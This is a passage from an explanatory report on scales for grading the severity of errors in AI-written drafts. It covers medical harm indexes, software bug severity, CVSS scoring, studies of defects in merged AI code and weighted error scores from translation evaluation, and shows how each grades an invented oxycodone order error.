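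The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, has an index with nine categories. Users first decide whether the error reached the patient, then what the consequences were. The categories below follow the current version (NCC MERP, 2022), and the last column gives invented outcomes for the oxycodone order.

| Category | Definition | What might happen after the order |
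|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The faulty note is in the record, and nobody has used it |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A pharmacist queries the prescription |
| C | Reached the patient without harm | She takes the extra tablets and feels fine |
| D | Needed monitoring to confirm no harm, or intervention to prevent it | A nurse checks her breathing overnight, and it stays normal |
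| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | She becomes confused, and her doctor treats her at home |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | She spends two nights in hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | Lack of oxygen damages her brain |
| H | Needed intervention to sustain life | A ventilator keeps her alive until she recovers |
| I | Death | She dies |

The same missing words can end up in any of the nine categories, depending on luck, the patient's health and how alert other people were. NCC MERP describes the index as a way to classify an error "according to the severity of the outcome", and it does that well, but it is a much weaker measure of how dangerous the note was when the physician signed it. The order of the letters is debatable even as a ranking of outcomes, because a patient in category H may recover completely while a patient in category G never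 does.

The word "omission" can also mislead people who apply the index to documents. NCC MERP counts an error of omission, such as a missed dose, as reaching the patient. A penicillin allergy missing from a note is also an omission, but it doesn't reach the patient until somebody prescribes penicillin.

The third large scheme is British. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* has five levels of physical harm, along with four levels of psychological harm that staff record separately. The physical levels, slightly shortened, are:

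| Level | When it applies |
|---|---|
| No harm | The incident caused no physical harm |
| Low | At most extra observation or minor treatment, one further visit and a short course of oral medicine, with no effect on independence or on other treatment |
| Moderate | More care than that, but less than two extra weeks in hospital and less than six months of treatment; or independence limited for less than six months; or treatment made less successful |
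| Severe | Permanent harm, an immediate life-saving intervention, a probable loss of life expectancy, or care or lost independence beyond the limits for moderate harm |
| Fatal | The patient has died, and the incident may have contributed |

These definitions depend less on the rater's judgment than a word like "serious" does. For example, two raters who know that a patient spent nine extra days in hospital will both rule out low harm.

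The definitions have changed, however. Under NHS England's *Degree of harm FAQ* (2019), which the current guidance replaces, severe harm meant permanent harm. Staff could provisionally record a resuscitation as severe and change it to moderate if the patient recovered fully. The current guidance lists an immediate life-saving intervention as severe harm in its own right. The oxycodone patient who stops breathing and recovers would therefore move from moderate to severe, although NHS England says it did not intend to change the thresholds. A study that cites "the NHS scale" should state which version it used.

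### When the harm is only potential

NHS England tells staff to grade the actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about worse harm that might have followed. An incident that someone stopped in time counts as no harm. Researchers who grade AI drafts need to assess the harm an error could cause, but they often use an incident scale. Gates and colleagues found that some studies had used the NCC MERP index for actual harm and others for potential harm, and that some did not specify which.

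One problem with borrowing a scale this way is that, if raters apply the definitions literally, an error that nobody has acted on gets the lowest grade whatever it is. In a note signed five minutes ago, a lethal dose and a misspelt word would both fall into NCC MERP's category A, which the council labels "no error", or count as no harm under the NHS rules. To get a useful grade, raters have to treat the error as if it had reached a patient.

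Raters then have to invent what happened next, because the upper levels depend on facts that a draft doesn't contain, such as the length of a hospital stay. For the oxycodone order, one rater may picture a frail woman of 85 and another a man who has taken opioids for years. Researchers also give raters different instructions about how pessimistic to be. O'Kane and colleagues, who based their four levels on the NHS scheme, had reviewers consider the plausible consequence if the error spread uncorrected and someone acted on it. Gates and colleagues would ask a panel what harm the error "would be expected" to cause. Most people would expect the oxycodone order to cause drowsiness, but a fatal overdose is plausible. The wording of the instructions could therefore move the order from near the bottom of a scale to the top.

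Results for potential and actual harm are not comparable either. Gates and colleagues point out that staff intercept many errors, so the errors that hurt someone are a small fraction of those that could have. Staff are also less likely to notice and document minor harm, which makes recorded harm look more serious than it was. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the 5.3% of Davis drafts with a potentially serious error to the share of a hospital's incident reports that record severe harm.

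In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues adapted the AHRQ scale to measure potential harm. Three physicians graded the errors in notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote from five simulated ward rounds. Almost all the errors had the potential for low harm or none. The only error graded in the moderate-to-fatal category came from the older model.

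Both models left out that a patient took oxycodone at home and that it should be continued every four hours. Since none of the newer model's errors reached the moderate level, the physicians must have graded these omissions as low harm at most. That may be right in intensive care, where nurses watch the patient constantly and the drug chart is a separate document. A rater who considered the note alone might have worried about untreated pain or withdrawal and graded the omissions higher.

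Verma and colleagues' method of combining the ratings also favoured low grades. When the physicians differed by two points or more, they discussed the error. Otherwise the researchers took the average and labelled anything above 0 and below 2 as low harm. If two physicians grade an error 2 and the third grades it 1, the average is 1.67, so the error counts as low harm even though most of the raters graded it moderate.

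The average grade also understates the difference between the models. It was 0.61 for the older model and 0.53 for the newer one, a gap that could be due to chance. But the older model made about 32 errors per case and the newer one about 20. Multiplying the average grade by the number of errors gives roughly 20 points of potential harm per case for the older model and 11 for the newer.

Gates and colleagues propose two matching scales, one for potential harm and one for actual harm. Both run from 0 to 4, and their level descriptions are nearly identical, except that one set begins "there was potential for" and the other "there was actual". Level 1 is minor temporary harm that requires monitoring at most. At level 2 the patient also needs a small change in care, such as a blood test. Level 3 covers major temporary harm or minor permanent harm, and level 4 covers life-threatening harm, death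 or major permanent harm. When rating potential harm, the panel must assume that nobody detected the error and that it reached the patient. The researchers had not yet validated the scales when they published them. The wording also leaves some doubt about how pessimistic the panel should be, because the panel is asked about expected harm but the level descriptions refer to potential harm.

They also recommend that researchers stop writing "error severity" without specifying which kind of harm they mean. For residual errors, severity means potential harm. This is a fairer basis for judging a reviewer than actual harm, because a doctor who signs a faulty note doesn't control whether a pharmacist catches the mistake before it hurts the patient.

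The argument for grading actual harm is that almost any medication error could kill some patient in some circumstances, so a panel grading potential harm could put most errors in the top grade. Outcomes are the only way to check whether errors graded 4 hurt people more than errors graded 2. Few scales have passed such a check. Gates and colleagues cite a review of 61 studies of prescribing errors, which found 40 different tools. Only two met the reviewers' standards for both rater agreement and validity: the NCC MERP index for actual harm, and a ten-point scale by Dean and Barber for potential harm. That result doesn't support using the NCC MERP index to grade potential harm.

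### Combining severity with likelihood

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and each cell gives a level of risk. Asgari and colleagues adapted theirs from safety rules for medical devices. It has five classes of consequence, which depend partly on how many patients are affected:

| Consequence | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity, several patients |
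| Major | The same, one patient |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, one patient |
| Significant | Minor injury without early recovery, one patient |
| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery, or inconvenience, one patient |

"Major" means something different here than in the study's first stage, where it covered any error that could change diagnosis or management. An error rated major in the first stage can still have only a minor consequence in the matrix.

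Likelihood also has five classes, which Asgari and colleagues assigned by how often errors appeared in the notes, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). Their likelihood is therefore the chance that the scribe makes an error, not the chance that an error hurts someone. This helps a company decide which fault in its product to fix first, but it is much less useful for grading an error in a signed note. That error has already happened, so what matters is whether anyone will act on it before someone else notices it.

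A single risk score can also make very different problems look alike. Suppose a matrix rates consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. If a scribe drops "as needed" from an opioid order in 4% of its notes, the consequence is major (4) and the likelihood is low (2), for a score of 8. A fault that could cause a slow-healing minor injury (2) and appears in 70% of notes (4) also scores 8. A hospital might reasonably care far more about one than the other, but it couldn't tell them apart from the score.

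In its 2019 FAQ, NHS England advised against using a risk matrix to grade harm, because harm is only one of the things a matrix measures. Hospitals that wanted a matrix score could keep it in a separate field. Keeping the two separate also prevents a severity-weighted score from counting frequency twice. Such a score adds up every error, so frequent errors already count more without being given a higher weight.

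### The oxycodone order on each scale

These grades assume that the physician has just signed the note, except where the scale needs an outcome.

| Scale | What the rater decides | Grade for the missing "as needed" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant or not (O’Kane and colleagues) | Could it mislead a reader unnoticed and affect care? | Significant |
| Major or minor (Asgari and colleagues) | Could it change diagnosis or management? | Major |
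| 0 to 5 (Taylor and colleagues) | How great is the risk if nobody corrects it? | Anywhere from 2 to 5 |
| 0 to 4, potential harm (Gates and colleagues) | What harm would it cause if it reached a patient? | 1 or 2 for drowsiness, 4 for stopped breathing |
| AHRQ levels | How much harm remained after treatment? | No harm yet; later, anything up to severe |
| NCC MERP index | Did it reach the patient, and what happened? | A now; later, anything up to I |
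| NHS England levels | What was the actual impact? | No harm yet; severe if she needs resuscitation |
| Risk matrix (Asgari and colleagues) | How bad is it, and how often does it occur? | Major consequence, low likelihood if it occurs in 4% of notes |

The two simplest scales give the clearest answers, but only because they can't make finer distinctions. The Davis scale gives a range because its wording and its examples conflict. An opioid given around the clock seems to fit the description of a serious and imminent risk, which would make the error a 4 or 5. But the closest published example, which the Davis physician graded 2, is an instruction to take a medicine for one month when the doctor had made continuing it conditional. In both cases the scribe dropped a condition from a medication instruction. The drug probably explains much of the difference, but Taylor and colleagues do not name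 the one in their example.

On the scale of cosmetic, functional and harmful errors, the oxycodone order is harmful because someone could be hurt. With three broad grades, raters don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4, but they still need to picture the same situation. A workable instruction would be to assume that someone follows the note exactly, that nobody catches the error, and that the patient is the one described in the note. Raters should also be told whether to grade the most likely consequence, which for the oxycodone order is drowsiness, or the worst plausible one, which is death.

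## Severity levels from software engineering

Medical scales grade harm to a patient, but most software defects injure nobody, so software teams usually grade them by how much of the program stops working and whether the user can work around the problem. AI systems write a great deal of code, and these grades apply directly to those drafts. Developers accept a draft by *merging* it, or adding it to the project's shared code. A defect that remains after merging is a residual error, like a wrong dose in a signed note.

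### From blocker to trivial

Developers record defects in a bug tracker, a database where each report has a field for severity. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation Using Source Code Metrics* (Mashhadi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) points out that severity has no standard formal definition, and projects label it differently. The levels below come from Eclipse, a family of programming tools, as listed in *Are These Bugs Really “Normal”?* (Saha, Lawall and colleagues, 2015). The examples come from an invented program that clinics use to book appointments.

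| Level | Eclipse's definition, slightly shortened | In the booking program |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | Blocks development or testing, with no workaround | The new version won't start, so nobody can test it |
| Critical | Crash, loss of data or severe memory leak | Saving one booking deletes the rest of the day's |
| Major | Major loss of function | Nobody can cancel an appointment |
| Normal | Some loss of function in specific circumstances | Cancelling fails for appointments made by phone |
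| Minor | Minor loss of function, or an easy workaround | The search finds surnames only in capitals |
| Trivial | Cosmetic, such as misspelt or misaligned text | The heading reads "Appointmnets" |

The top level, blocker, describes an effect on developers. If they catch a blocker before release, users never see it. For users, the worst level is usually critical, because a critical error may destroy work that they can't recover.

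"Normal" is the default severity label in Eclipse's bug tracker, and 79% of the 66,725 fixed bugs that Saha and colleagues counted had it. Ten students regraded 500 of the "normal" reports, with two students grading each report. They concluded that 65% were not normal and that almost a quarter were severe. These percentages are rough because the two students often disagreed. Duplicate reports of one bug also sometimes have different severity labels in trackers. Still, a researcher who adds up severity labels from a tracker should not assume that "normal" means moderate.

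### Why severity and priority have separate fields

Many bug trackers have a field for priority as well as one for severity. The two often depend on different people's knowledge. Whoever runs into a defect can describe what it does, while a manager knows the release date, the cost of a fix and what other work is waiting. In the company project studied in *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (Vetro’, Zazworka and colleagues, 2012), the tracker had both fields, and the end user filled in the severity.

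DevelopSense's *Severity vs. Priority*, a post on a software-testing blog, describes a bug that is severe but low in priority. Microsoft Word 2010 would hang if a user chose lowercase Roman numerals for page numbers and entered 32768. A hang can make someone lose their work, but hardly anyone numbers a page that way, so a manager with a week until release could reasonably leave the bug unfixed.

For the reverse, suppose a shop's website displays "HEADLINE GOES HERE" on the evening before a nationally advertised sale. Every button works and every order goes through, so the defect is trivial, but the manager will still want it fixed before anything else.

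Keeping the severity and priority fields separate matters for a severity-weighted score. If researchers took their weights from the priority field, the score could improve when managers postponed some serious bugs because a deadline was close, even though the bugs would still be in the code.

A low priority is also only as reliable as the team's understanding of the cause. DevelopSense notes that the Word hang could, in theory, be a symptom of a flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer. The post also describes how incentives distort severity grades, since a programmer whose employer counts top-severity bugs has a reason to grade them lower. The same worry applies to AI drafts, because neither the vendor nor the person who accepted the draft is an ideal judge of how serious its errors are.

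### Sorting defects by type and trigger

A severity label doesn't tell a team what went wrong or why nobody noticed earlier. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, described a scheme developed at IBM to answer those questions. "Orthogonal" means that the categories are distinct, so that each defect fits only one. The programmer who fixes a defect chooses one of eight types:

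| Type | What the fix changes |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, requiring a formal design change |
| Interface | How the component communicates with others |
| Checking | How the program validates data before using it |
| Assignment | A few lines, such as a starting value |
| Timing/serialization | How the program manages shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Libraries, change management or version control |
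| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | How the program carries out a task, without a design change |

The programmer also records whether something was missing or incorrect, which closely matches the distinction between omission and commission. Chillarege and colleagues based the defect types on the fix because a programmer knows what the fix changed but often has to guess where the defect originated.

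The mix of defect types helps locate problems in a team's process. In one IBM component with a troubled history, function defects rose to almost half of the total during the last phase of testing, when they should have been rare. The researchers concluded that the team needed to review the design again, since more testing would mostly have found further symptoms.

A *trigger* is the condition that allows a defect to surface. In IBM's MVS operating system, the main trigger for defects that corrupted memory was boundary conditions, such as a value at the edge of its permitted range. Unlucky timing, which many people had believed was the main trigger, accounted for only 12.4% of these defects. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions was therefore a better use of effort than testing the system on more kinds of hardware.

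Chillarege and colleagues treat severity as a measure of a defect's effect, separate from its type and trigger. IBM usually graded it from 1 to 4. An assignment defect may need only a one-line fix, but it could kill someone if that line sets the default frequency of methotrexate to daily. Code size is also a poor guide to severity. Mashhadi and colleagues examined 3,358 faulty methods (small units of code) from 19 Java projects and found that length was the worst predictor of how severe a bug was, though it was among the best predictors of whether a method had one.

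### Scoring a security flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is for rating flaws that an attacker can exploit. An analyst states several properties of the flaw rather than choosing a grade directly, and a calculator turns those properties into a score from 0 to 10. The current rules are in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) from FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security teams.

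Suppose an AI system writes a search page for a clinic's public website, and a developer merges it. The page passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor can therefore type commands of their own, an attack known as SQL injection, and read, change or delete every patient record. The analyst sets eleven base metrics:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Anyone on the internet can reach the page |
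| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no defences to get around |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack works under ordinary conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The page needs no login |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to click on anything |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of this system | High for all three | The attacker can read, alter and delete all the records |
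| The same three for other systems | None for all three | The damage stays within this system |

The calculator does not add these values up. FIRST divided about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the resulting order to assign scores. Six digits identify each group, and 0 is the worst level for each digit. For the search page they are:

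1. Attack vector, privileges and user interaction: 0
2. Attack complexity and requirements: 0
3. Impact on this system: 0
4. Impact on other systems: 2
5. Whether attackers are exploiting the flaw: 0, because the calculator assumes the worst when the analyst has no information
6. Impact combined with how much the clinic needs its data to stay private, accurate and available: 0, for the same reason

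The flaw therefore belongs to group 000200, which scores 9.3. Milder combinations within a group can score a fraction of a point lower, but no deduction applies here. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical, so this flaw is critical.

The clinic can then adjust the score to its own situation. Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest as they were.

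| What the clinic establishes | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 9.3 | Critical |
| The page is reachable only from an isolated internal network | 8.7 | High |
| Nobody has reported an attack or published a way to carry one out | 8.1 | High |
| A tampered record could seriously injure a patient | 10.0 | Critical |

Many published scores leave out this step. Those in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) don't account for current threats or a particular organisation's circumstances, so the clinic would have to assess both itself.

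A CVSS score is broader than severity as defined for residual errors. It includes how easy the attack is, so the same flaw would score lower if the attacker had to stand next to the computer, even though the damage would be the same. The impact metrics alone are closer to severity. The scores also come from a ranking, so a flaw that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4, and the sum of several flaws' scores has no clear meaning.

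FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the metric values used to calculate it, so a reader who thinks the search page does need a login can change that value and recalculate the score.

### What carries over to prose

Three ideas from software grading are useful for drafts of any kind: what observably fails, whether the user has a workaround, and how far the effect spreads. If a signed note sends the arthritis patient to the wrong physiotherapy clinic, she turns up and has no appointment. The receptionist can redirect her and the mistake affects only one visit, so this functional error is fairly mild for its grade. The same wrong address in a template that the clinic uses for every referral would waste many more people's time.

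A workaround helps only if someone notices that they need one. A receptionist who can't cancel an appointment in the booking program knows at once that something is wrong. Someone who reads "methotrexate 15 mg once daily" may not notice the error, because the sentence looks like any other. A rater should hesitate to lower the grade of a prose error on the grounds that the reader could have phoned the doctor.

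The upper levels don't map well onto the scale of cosmetic, functional and harmful. Eclipse reserves "critical" for crashes, lost data and memory leaks, which a prose error rarely causes. A rater who applied the definitions literally could class the methotrexate error as trivial because it is only a wrong word. Errors in code can instead be rated too high. A crash in a video game is critical by Eclipse's definition but only functional on the other scale, because at worst the player loses an evening. Trivial defects are generally cosmetic, but at the other levels a rater has to judge afresh who could get hurt.

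Unlike most prose errors, code defects can also stay hidden. The wrong dose is on the page when the doctor signs, and a reader who knows the right one can see it. A merged function may pass every test for a year and fail when another team changes the program that calls it. The closest equivalent in prose is an omission, such as the missing penicillin allergy, which does no damage until someone prescribes an antibiotic. Inspecting code on the day of the merge will miss some defects, so researchers also need to follow it for months afterwards.

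### Graded defects in merged AI code

Few studies appear to grade defects in AI-written code after people have reviewed and merged it. Xia and Miller (2026) say in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that almost everything known about the quality of such code comes from measurements at or before merging. Their study and one other come close to filling this gap, but a program assigned the grades in both.

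The other study, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), covers 1,210 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 206 Python projects. AI agents wrote all of them to fix bugs. The researchers ran SonarQube, a program that checks code against a list of rules, on each project before and after the merge, and counted the new problems. About 16% of the pull requests introduced at least one. A "code smell" is a pattern that makes code harder to maintain.

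| SonarQube's grade | New bugs | New code smells |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | 41 | 3 |
| Critical | 0 | 530 |
| Major | 7 | 275 |
| Minor | 0 | 156 |
| Info | 0 | 95 |
| Total | 48 | 1,059 |

SonarQube also flagged 83 pieces of security-sensitive code for review and rated seven of them high risk. There were few bugs, but most were at the highest severity level. Almost half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which in Python normally stop the program with an error when that line runs.

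"Critical" has a different meaning in this table than at Eclipse. SonarQube rated 28 smells as critical in the pull requests by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These were probably the 22 repeated pieces of text and 6 overcomplicated functions found in the same pull requests, since those also add up to 28. They make the code tiresome to maintain, but a user might never notice them. A severity-weighted score that treated all 530 critical smells as serious errors would be badly inflated.

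Automatic grades call for caution more generally. When Mashhadi and colleagues tested two other code checkers, SpotBugs and Infer, on known Java bugs, both were poor at finding the bugs and worse at grading them. SonarQube may do better, but Cynthia and colleagues caution that its labels may not fully reflect the risk in real use. Their study also has no human-written pull requests for comparison.

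Xia and Miller compared AI agents with people in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, checking each commit, or recorded change, with Semgrep, a program that looks for security weaknesses. For the same number of lines, the agents introduced 1.14 times as many weaknesses as people did, but 1.51 times as many high-severity ones (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.70). A plain count therefore understates the gap, and giving the high-severity weaknesses more weight would move the ratio from 1.14 towards 1.51. For known vulnerabilities in the outside software that a project uses, weighting by severity would make little difference, because the ratio was 1.10 overall and 1.15 for the serious ones.

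Xia and Miller also found that, within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human-written lines. These fixes have no severity grades, so a corrected error message counts the same as a repair that stops data loss.

Other studies follow merged code but don't grade its defects by severity. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many the developers reverted, or undid. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for the agent Devin. Reverting is a drastic step, but it doesn't reliably indicate severity, because a team can undo a harmless change it dislikes and repair a dangerous one without undoing it. In a company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers opened a bug-fix pull request within a week somewhat more often after AI-written changes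 than after others. They also opened more pull requests for new features, which suggests that they were simply busier.

Xia and Miller's result is more relevant to residual errors than Kraishan's security results, which seem to conflict with it. Kraishan found a suspicious security pattern in only 2.9% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. But Kraishan's data end in July 2025, the method matched simple text patterns without grading them, and the sample included pull requests that developers never merged.

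It is also unclear how much of this code anyone reviewed. Cynthia and colleagues note that projects increasingly merge AI pull requests with little or no human intervention. Codex wrote 78% of the pull requests in their sample. In Kraishan's data, which come from the same collection, only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests have review records. Some reviews may have left no record, but *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that among AI pull requests nobody had commented on, the accepted ones added about as many quality problems and vulnerabilities as the rejected ones. Merging is weak evidence that a person looked for defects in such code. Xia and Miller found that AI code needed more later changes, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The link was barely statistically significant, and those projects may differ in other ways.

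Studies of unreviewed code are much more common. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists many that test AI code for correctness or security before merging, and *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) applies SonarQube's severity levels to newly generated code. In an early experiment that Kraishan cites, about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested in security-related tasks was vulnerable. That is an error rate for drafts, and a careful reviewer might have rejected most of the vulnerable code. Estimating the survival share for code would require grading the same changes before review and after merging, which neither Cynthia and colleagues nor Xia and Miller did.

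## Turning grades into weights

With three grades, the formula for a severity-weighted score is:

- severity-weighted score = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃) ÷ L

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of cosmetic, functional and harmful errors, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, and L is either the number of outputs or their total length. Suppose a clinic audits 40 signed notes totaling 12,000 words and finds 60 cosmetic errors, 8 functional ones and 2 harmful ones. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the weighted sum is 60 + 40 + 50 = 150, which is 3.75 per note or 12.5 per thousand words.

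The choice of L can matter as much as the weights. If daily methotrexate is the only error in a 100-word note, the note scores 250 per thousand words. The same error in a 400-word note scores 62.5, although the patient is in the same danger. A vendor could therefore improve its scribe's score by making the notes longer, which is another reason to score clinic notes per note. Length is a better divisor for translations, because the original text largely determines their length and a longer text gives the translator more chances to make errors.

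### From telephone equipment to translation

Weighted scores are about a century old. *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928) described a rating for equipment and materials entering the plant of the Bell System, the American telephone network. The Bell System also found it useful for measuring the workmanship of individual operators, which is close to scoring the people who review AI drafts. *A Study of Demerit-EWMA Control Charts* credits Dodge (1928) with four classes of defect, each worth a fixed number of penalty points, or demerits:

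| Class | Typical defect | Demerits |
|---|---|---|
| A | The product hardly works, or could injure its user | 100 |
| B | The product may fail, wear out early or cost more to maintain | 50 |
| C | The finish or appearance has a major flaw | 10 |
| D | The finish or appearance has a minor flaw | 1 |

An inspector who checks 50 telephones and finds one class B defect (50 demerits), three class C (10 each) and twenty class D (1 each) counts 100 demerits, or 2 per telephone. *Statistical methods in quality control X* (1946) explains why a factory would count demerits. The percentage of defective units is usually good enough for a simple product, but not for one that inspectors check for many characteristics. A clinic note is closer to the second kind of product, since nearly every note has some flaw.

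The same arithmetic is the core of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework for grading translation errors. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give its default weights:

| MQM grade | Meaning, slightly shortened | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
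| Minor | Limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on understanding, reliability or use | 5 |
| Critical | The whole text is unfit for its purpose, or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

The evaluator adds up the penalty points and usually converts them to a rate per thousand words. A translation of 2,000 words with six minor errors and two major ones has 16 points, or 8 per thousand. It passes if the client's limit is 10 per thousand, but fails if the client, perhaps a law firm, sets the limit at 5. Clients can also give extra weight to some types of error, such as accuracy errors in a contract or style errors in an advertisement.

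Lommel and colleagues recommend weights that grow exponentially from grade to grade to reflect the rising risk, but they leave the actual numbers to whoever sets up the evaluation. They also report that dividing by length works badly across texts of very different sizes. A large buyer of translations told them that one major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample, but its evaluators wanted to fail a seven-page sample at three or four such errors, not seven.

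Some researchers turn the penalty into a score out of 100. *LQM* (2026), which uses the weights 1, 5 and 25, divides the penalty by the number of words, subtracts the result from 1, multiplies by 100 and replaces any negative score with zero. A single critical error, with a weight of 25, therefore reduces the score of a 25-word sentence to zero, and a second one can't lower it further.

### How translation researchers settled on 5

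At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), researchers test translation systems on a shared set of texts. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant of MQM that the conference used for several years. In that study, professional translators marked errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, with ten versions of each text, including some by humans. Three raters checked each segment (roughly a sentence) and marked at most five errors in it.

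Freitag and colleagues left out the critical grade because its definition often depends on context, and they expected raters to disagree about the line between major and critical errors. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each weight, they resampled the data repeatedly to see how stable the ranking of the systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems. The exceptions were minor punctuation errors, which counted 0.1, and segments too garbled to mark up, which counted 25.

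This is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking translation systems, but it provides no evidence that a major error is five times as bad for a reader as a minor one. A weight chosen this way for clinic notes would have no connection to what happens to patients. Stability can also be a weak guide. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and found the most stable ranking when minor, major and critical errors were weighted 1, 5 and 10. But the rank correlation was only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect, and the other three sets gave about 0.05.

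The new scores reordered the systems in the 2020 contest dramatically:

| Version | Languages | Rank in the contest | Rank by weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-P, a deliberately free human translation | English to German | 10 | 3 |
| Online-B | English to German | 5 | 9 |
| Human-B | Chinese to English | 9 | 2 |
| DiDi_NLP | Chinese to English | 2 | 9 |

The contest ranked only nine of the ten Chinese-to-English versions, so those ranks are not exactly comparable. Human translators still ranked highest in both languages, which undercut claims that machines had already matched them.

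Better raters apparently changed the ranking more than the choice of 5 as a weight did. The ranking stayed almost the same when Freitag and colleagues had other professional translators rate each segment from 0 to 6, and when they counted only the major errors. The contest had used crowd workers for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

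The systems in that ranking are long out of date, and WMT has largely stopped ranking by a weighted sum. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed having raters mark minor and major errors and then score the segment from 0 to 100. They objected that researchers were not dividing the weighted sum by length, so a segment with two major errors scored −10, and the same text written twice scored −20 although the translation was no worse. They also objected that raters sometimes marked one mistake in two places, as when a wrong German verb for "enter" led to the wrong auxiliary verb. The raters' scores matched an independent expert ranking better than a weighted sum of the errors they had marked.

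According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), the organisers used this method for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated. WMT (2026) moved to a version that shows the rater several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that showing three at once cut the time per segment by 31% and brought different raters' scores closer together. The paper ranks systems by their average score.

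Other parts of the field still use weights. WMT converts the translation errors that automatic programs detect into a score by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, a ratio of 4 to 1. The professional annotators in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still graded errors under guidelines adapted from Freitag and colleagues. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) has an AI judge score each error out of 100 instead of assigning it a grade.

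An overall score from the rater works well for ranking translation systems but less well for clinic notes. Each rater still decides how much an error should matter, but nobody else can see that decision or recalculate the score with different weights. Averages also hide rare, serious errors. If 99 notes score 95 and one with a lethal dose scores 0, the average is 94.05, whereas a list of graded errors would still show the lethal dose.

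### Grades are only an order

The main objection to weights is that grades only rank errors by severity. A harmful error is by definition worse than a functional one, but not by any fixed ratio. The weights 1, 2 and 3 fit the ranking as well as 1, 5 and 25 or 1, 10 and 1,000 do. Choosing among them requires a value judgment about how many errors of one grade are as bad as one error of another.

The two classic scales can rank the same two products in opposite orders, and no measurement of the products could settle which scale is right. Suppose one product has a single error in the top grade and another has three errors in the grade below. Dodge's scale gives the first product 100 demerits and the second 150, so the second is worse. The MQM scale gives the first 25 penalty points and the second 15, so the first is worse.

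Adding weights together also lets many minor errors outweigh a severe one. If a typo counts 1 and an overdose counts 25, a note with 26 typos scores worse than a note with one overdose. Raising the overdose's weight to 1,000 only raises the number of typos needed to 1,001. Someone who believes that no number of typos is as bad as a death cannot express that view with any finite weight.

One response is to ask practitioners for the ratio. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, a comparison of human interpreters with commercial programs that translate live speech, Ding (2026) asked ten working interpreters how many minor errors would damage communication as much as one major error. The median and the most common answer were both five. This question concerns the consequences of errors, unlike a test of ranking stability. But the consultation was informal, and a hospital could not use the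 answers to weigh a missing allergy against a wrong clinic address.

### Separate limits for each grade

An auditor can set a separate limit for each grade instead of weighing one grade against another. A clinic might reject any note that has a harmful error, more than one functional error or more than ten cosmetic ones. Similarly, Lommel and colleagues note that in many quality systems a single critical error fails the whole translation, however good the rest is.

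Their example of an acceptable error rate, 10 minor or 2 major errors per thousand words, is a single limit on a weighted score. With weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, both amounts come to 10 points, as do five minor errors plus one major error.

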